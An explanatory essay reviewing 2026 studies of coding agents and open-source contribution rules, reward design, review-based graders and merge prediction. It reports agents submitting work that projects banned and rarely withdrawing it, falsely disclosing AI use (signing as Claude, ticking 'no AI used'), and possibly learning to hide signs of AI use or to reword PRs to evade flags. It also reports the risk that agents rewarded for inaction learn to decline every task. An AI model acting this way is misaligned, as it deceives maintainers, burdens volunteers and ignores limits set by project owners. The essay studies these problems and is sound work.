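Current agents rarely look for a project's rules, and they are especially bad at following rules that tell them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents by giving them issues to fix in copies of 49 projects. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an agent broke the rule under test, the researchers named the rule and asked the agent to correct its work.

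| What the project's rule requires | Followed without help | Followed in total, after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | 0% for all four | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a particular step to a person | 0% for all four | 0–33% |

Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when the researchers quoted the ban in the agents' instructions from the start, the agents rarely obeyed it. GPT-5.5 declined the work in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never declined. When later asked to withdraw the banned work, the agents did so in 13 of 117 runs.

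A disclosure can also be false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude's, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. Training is one remedy, but the software that runs an agent already has the model's name and could add it automatically.

These results don't show how often agents would actually send banned work. Each agent had instructions to fix an issue, and the researchers counted its commits and PR description as a submission. An operator could still read the policy and send nothing. The figures for leaving a step to a person are also rough because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

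Dang and colleagues tested other models on ordinary contribution rules and found a similar problem. Agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs, even when they were told to look and given the location. Putting the rules in a single file raised compliance by about nine percentage points on average. Half of the breaches happened before the agent packaged its final commit, for example in how it ran the tests, so a grader given only the patch would have missed them. Some recorded breaches may not be real, because human reviewers rejected about 13% of a sample of the automatic checks.

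### When a pull request is worth sending

Once an agent has met the conditions, it still has to decide whether its patch is worth a maintainer's time. A simple rule is to submit only if:

chance of merging × benefit if merged > review cost

Maintainers spend time reviewing a PR even if they close it, but the project benefits only if they merge it. The benefit is the time the patch would save people, minus the time needed to maintain it. The table applies the rule to three patches, using invented numbers.

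| | Large patch, big gain | Small patch, modest gain | Small patch nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 1,200 | 20 | 20 |
| Benefit if merged | 20 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Chance of merging | 15% | 60% | 84% |
| Chance × benefit | 3 hours | 0.9 hours | 0.08 hours |
| Review cost | 4 hours | 0.25 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Expected result | −1 hour | +0.65 hours | −0.17 hours |

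The agent should send only the small patch with a modest gain. The large patch offers over 13 times the benefit, but it is too likely to take four hours of review and then go unmerged. The unneeded patch is the most likely to be merged, but it still isn't worth reviewing. If the agent has only the large and unneeded patches to offer, it should send nothing.

The large patch would be worth sending if its chance of being merged were above 20% (4 ÷ 20), so an agent that slightly overestimated that chance would send it.

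Asking first could make the large patch worthwhile. Suppose a question in an issue takes a maintainer five minutes, and there is a 30% chance that they want the change. If they do, the patch has a 50% chance of being merged, and if they don't, it has none. The overall chance is still 15%, but the agent now submits only after a yes:

0.3 × (0.5 × 20 − 4) − 0.08 = about +1.7 hours

Asking turns an expected loss of an hour into a gain because maintainers usually avoid the four-hour review. It also matches what Icechunk already requires for large AI-assisted changes. But agents could also flood a project with questions. A hundred five-minute questions would take more than eight hours to answer, so a limit on PRs might need a matching limit on questions.

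The rule also obscures that users get most of the benefit while maintainers do the reviewing. With enough users, it could justify almost any demand on a volunteer, even for savings as small as those at matplotlib. A project should therefore be able to decide which benefits count and how much review it can offer. An overloaded project could count each hour of review as two, and the small useful patch would still pass.

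### Rewarding an agent for sending nothing

An agent will learn to hold back only if doing so earns a higher reward. The table shows the average reward for the large patch under three scoring methods.

| Reward | Send the large patch | Send nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a merge and 0 for anything else | 0.15 | 0 |
| Benefit minus review cost, with −2 for an unfinished task | −1 | −2 |
| Benefit minus review cost, with 0 for sending nothing | −1 | 0 |

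The agent learns to send the patch in the first two cases. In the first, the reward is for merges, so a patch with any chance of being merged is better than no patch. In the second, the penalty for leaving a task unfinished outweighs the expected waste of maintainers' time.

Yang and colleagues argue that declining to contribute and handing work back to a person should count as successes. They suspect that agents rarely stop because their training never rewarded them for it, but they haven't tested this by training an agent differently.

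Early in training, when most of its patches may still be poor, an agent rewarded for inaction could learn to decline every task. Developers would need to mix tasks that a project wants done with duplicates, banned contributions and issues reserved for newcomers, so that an agent that always declined would fail all the wanted tasks.

The grader should also check why an agent stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex made no contribution in 19 of Yang and colleagues' runs on projects with AI bans. Each time, it had failed to solve the issue or given up, and it never mentioned the ban, so the researchers didn't count these runs as refusals.

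### Graders built from real reviews

Several groups have tried to turn reviewers' objections into automatic graders. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks with separate tests for the bug and for a requirement taken from a real review. In one case, a contributor to the data-validation library Pydantic added a requested feature by changing a public interface. A reviewer pointed out that this could break other people's code and suggested an extra parameter instead. Both versions would have passed a test of the feature alone.

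Of the 644 agent repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke a review requirement that the agents had received in writing. The researchers took each requirement from one project and added it to a suitable task in another, so the results don't show that the second project's maintainers would have insisted on it. The researchers left out requests about documentation and formatting because these were hard to test.

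In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,787 design requirements from reviews in six projects and used a language model to check patches against them. Fewer than half of the patches that resolved an issue met all the relevant requirements. Passing the tests had almost no association with meeting the requirements. Telling agents about the requirements reduced violations by at most 6.35 percentage points, and more than 30% remained.

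Other graders base their criteria on the project's code. The system in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) explores the repository and lists what a good patch should do before it sees any patches. This makes it less likely to favour patches that resemble a solution it has already seen. The criteria, each weighted from one to three, cover the scope of the edit, the requested behaviour, how the code would run, and side effects such as weaker tests. But the researchers refined the grader's instructions using test results, which could make it better at predicting those results than at finding problems the tests miss.

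People still need to check such criteria. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers edited 50 sets of criteria drafted by a language model and deleted material from 39. Ten sets followed the reference patch so closely that they could have ruled out other good solutions, and nine contained factual errors.

For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad patch, and write an unusual but valid patch to see whether the grader would reject it. They also asked Devin to find ways to cheat. A grader used in training needs this testing even more, because the agent will make thousands of attempts to raise its score.

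### Training an agent on code quality

At least one company, Xiaomi, has used this kind of grader to train its MiMo models. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An agent makes 16 attempts at each task. A second AI agent inspects all of them, runs checks where needed, and ranks those that pass the tests.

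The ranking starts from a weighted score for the suitability of the approach (30%), its precision (25%), how few unnecessary changes it makes (20%), its side effects (15%) and its fit with the existing code (10%). Attempts that relied on a leaked answer get no reward.

The method then divides the credit for success unequally, where credit is how strongly training reinforces an attempt. The table applies Xiaomi's settings to a smaller group of four attempts.

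| Attempt | Credit from tests alone | Credit after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with a clean, focused patch | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| Passes with some flaws | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Passes but rewrites code that nobody asked it to change | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Fails the tests | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The total credit for the passing attempts stays at 0.75. When the researchers reduced credit for the weaker patches without giving the difference to the better ones, training became unstable.

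After 28 training steps, the model trained with the ranking solved 62.2% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The model trained on tests alone solved 50.2%, but its performance had been collapsing. It had reached 58.5% at step 20, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is about four points. Claude Opus 5 also rated the code on 30 of the tasks, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 to the model trained with the ranking and 3.70 to the one trained on tests alone.

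So an agent can learn to write tidier patches without solving fewer tasks. But Claude Opus 5 applied the same five criteria used in training, and no maintainers judged the results, so it's unclear how much review time the better patches would save. The method also gives positive credit to any patch that passes honestly, including the one with the unrequested rewrite, and it can't teach an agent that a project didn't want the task done.

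### Predicting what maintainers will decide

The submission rule requires estimates of the chance of a merge and the review cost. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on AIDev using only information available when a PR opens. Their best models predicted merges with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of actual merges a model finds with the share of its predicted merges that are correct.

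A high F1 score is easy to reach when most PRs are merged. In a dataset where projects merged 85% of PRs, a program that always predicted a merge would score 0.92. The models were much worse at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge, which depend partly on how busy the reviewers are. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using the predictions only as advice.

Rejections are harder to predict. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, a language model trained on the titles and descriptions of agents' security PRs found 85% of the rejected ones, but its F1 was 0.64, so about half of the PRs it flagged had not been rejected. GPT-4o-mini, without special training, found only 18% of the rejected PRs. An agent using the trained model would hold back many PRs that projects would have merged, and it might learn to reword its descriptions to avoid being flagged.

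### Learning a project's norms or its prejudices

Projects' norms differ too much for an agent to learn a single standard of acceptable work. Dang and colleagues found that only 12 of their 823 requirements had similar rules in another project. Some rules conflict, such as Django's requirement that commit messages include an issue number, which the web framework Flask prohibits. An agent therefore needs to learn to find and follow each project's rules, and developers should test it on projects it hasn't seen in training.

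Unwritten norms are riskier to learn from past decisions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examines a large collection of merge decisions in which 71% of PRs came from projects that merged at least 85% of theirs, and another 14% came from projects that merged under 30%. A model could predict most of these decisions by recognizing the project, without learning anything about the code. Some labels were also wrong, with 66 PRs marked as rejected although a bot had merged them.

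A model could also learn to rate pull requests lower because they come from newcomers or bots. Some maintainers in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* objected to pull requests because they looked AI-generated. An agent trained to avoid having its pull requests closed for this reason might write better code, or it might only learn to hide the signs of AI use.

Developers can reduce this problem by hiding the sender's name and account type from the model that grades the patch, and by comparing patches only within the same project. Qi and colleagues' test of a Claude model on pairs of fixes suggests that the code and description contain useful information even without the sender's record. Hiding the name won't remove every clue, because agents often have recognizable writing styles. Past decisions also can't show what maintainers would have done with work they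 never read.

### Pleasing reviewers instead of helping the project

An agent trained to satisfy reviewers could accept a bad suggestion or hide a drawback they might not notice. Even experienced maintainers sometimes approve the wrong fix. Yu and colleagues describe a Django issue about duplicate database results. An early patch removed the duplicates with distinct(), passed all the tests and was quickly accepted. Maintainers later reverted it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers eventually compared three methods and chose a different one from distinct().

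When the researchers gave the issue to an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, it also chose distinct() and passed the benchmark's tests. Basing the reward on the first maintainers' approval would have rewarded the same mistake. Developers should therefore keep hidden tests and measured benefits in the score alongside reviewers' opinions. They could also check months later whether the project had kept the change, but that would be too slow for most training, and some projects reverse changes for unrelated reasons.

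### What training can't control

Operators and platforms may be better placed than agents to prevent some of these problems. Lamb thinks most people who send unreviewed AI-generated PRs mean well, and gives the example of somebody who tells an agent to "find and fix bugs in open source projects". An agent with good judgment could ask which software the person uses and whether they will review the work. But the person can ignore these questions or switch to an agent that doesn't ask them.

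Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing bans outside the agent, for example with an automatic check that blocks merges or a bot that closes AI-generated PRs. A platform can also count PRs across many operators, which a single agent can't do.

External controls also have gaps. A check that blocks a merge doesn't save review time if a maintainer has already read the patch, and a bot can only close AI-generated PRs that it recognizes. Operators can prevent some of these PRs by reading the project's policy before they start an agent. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues advised developers to treat bots as "socio-technical" applications and design them around people's interactions as well as the task. They suggested letting maintainers delay notifications until a PR had passed its tests. Coding agents could do something similar without new training by keeping each PR as a draft until the checks pass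 and the operator has read it.
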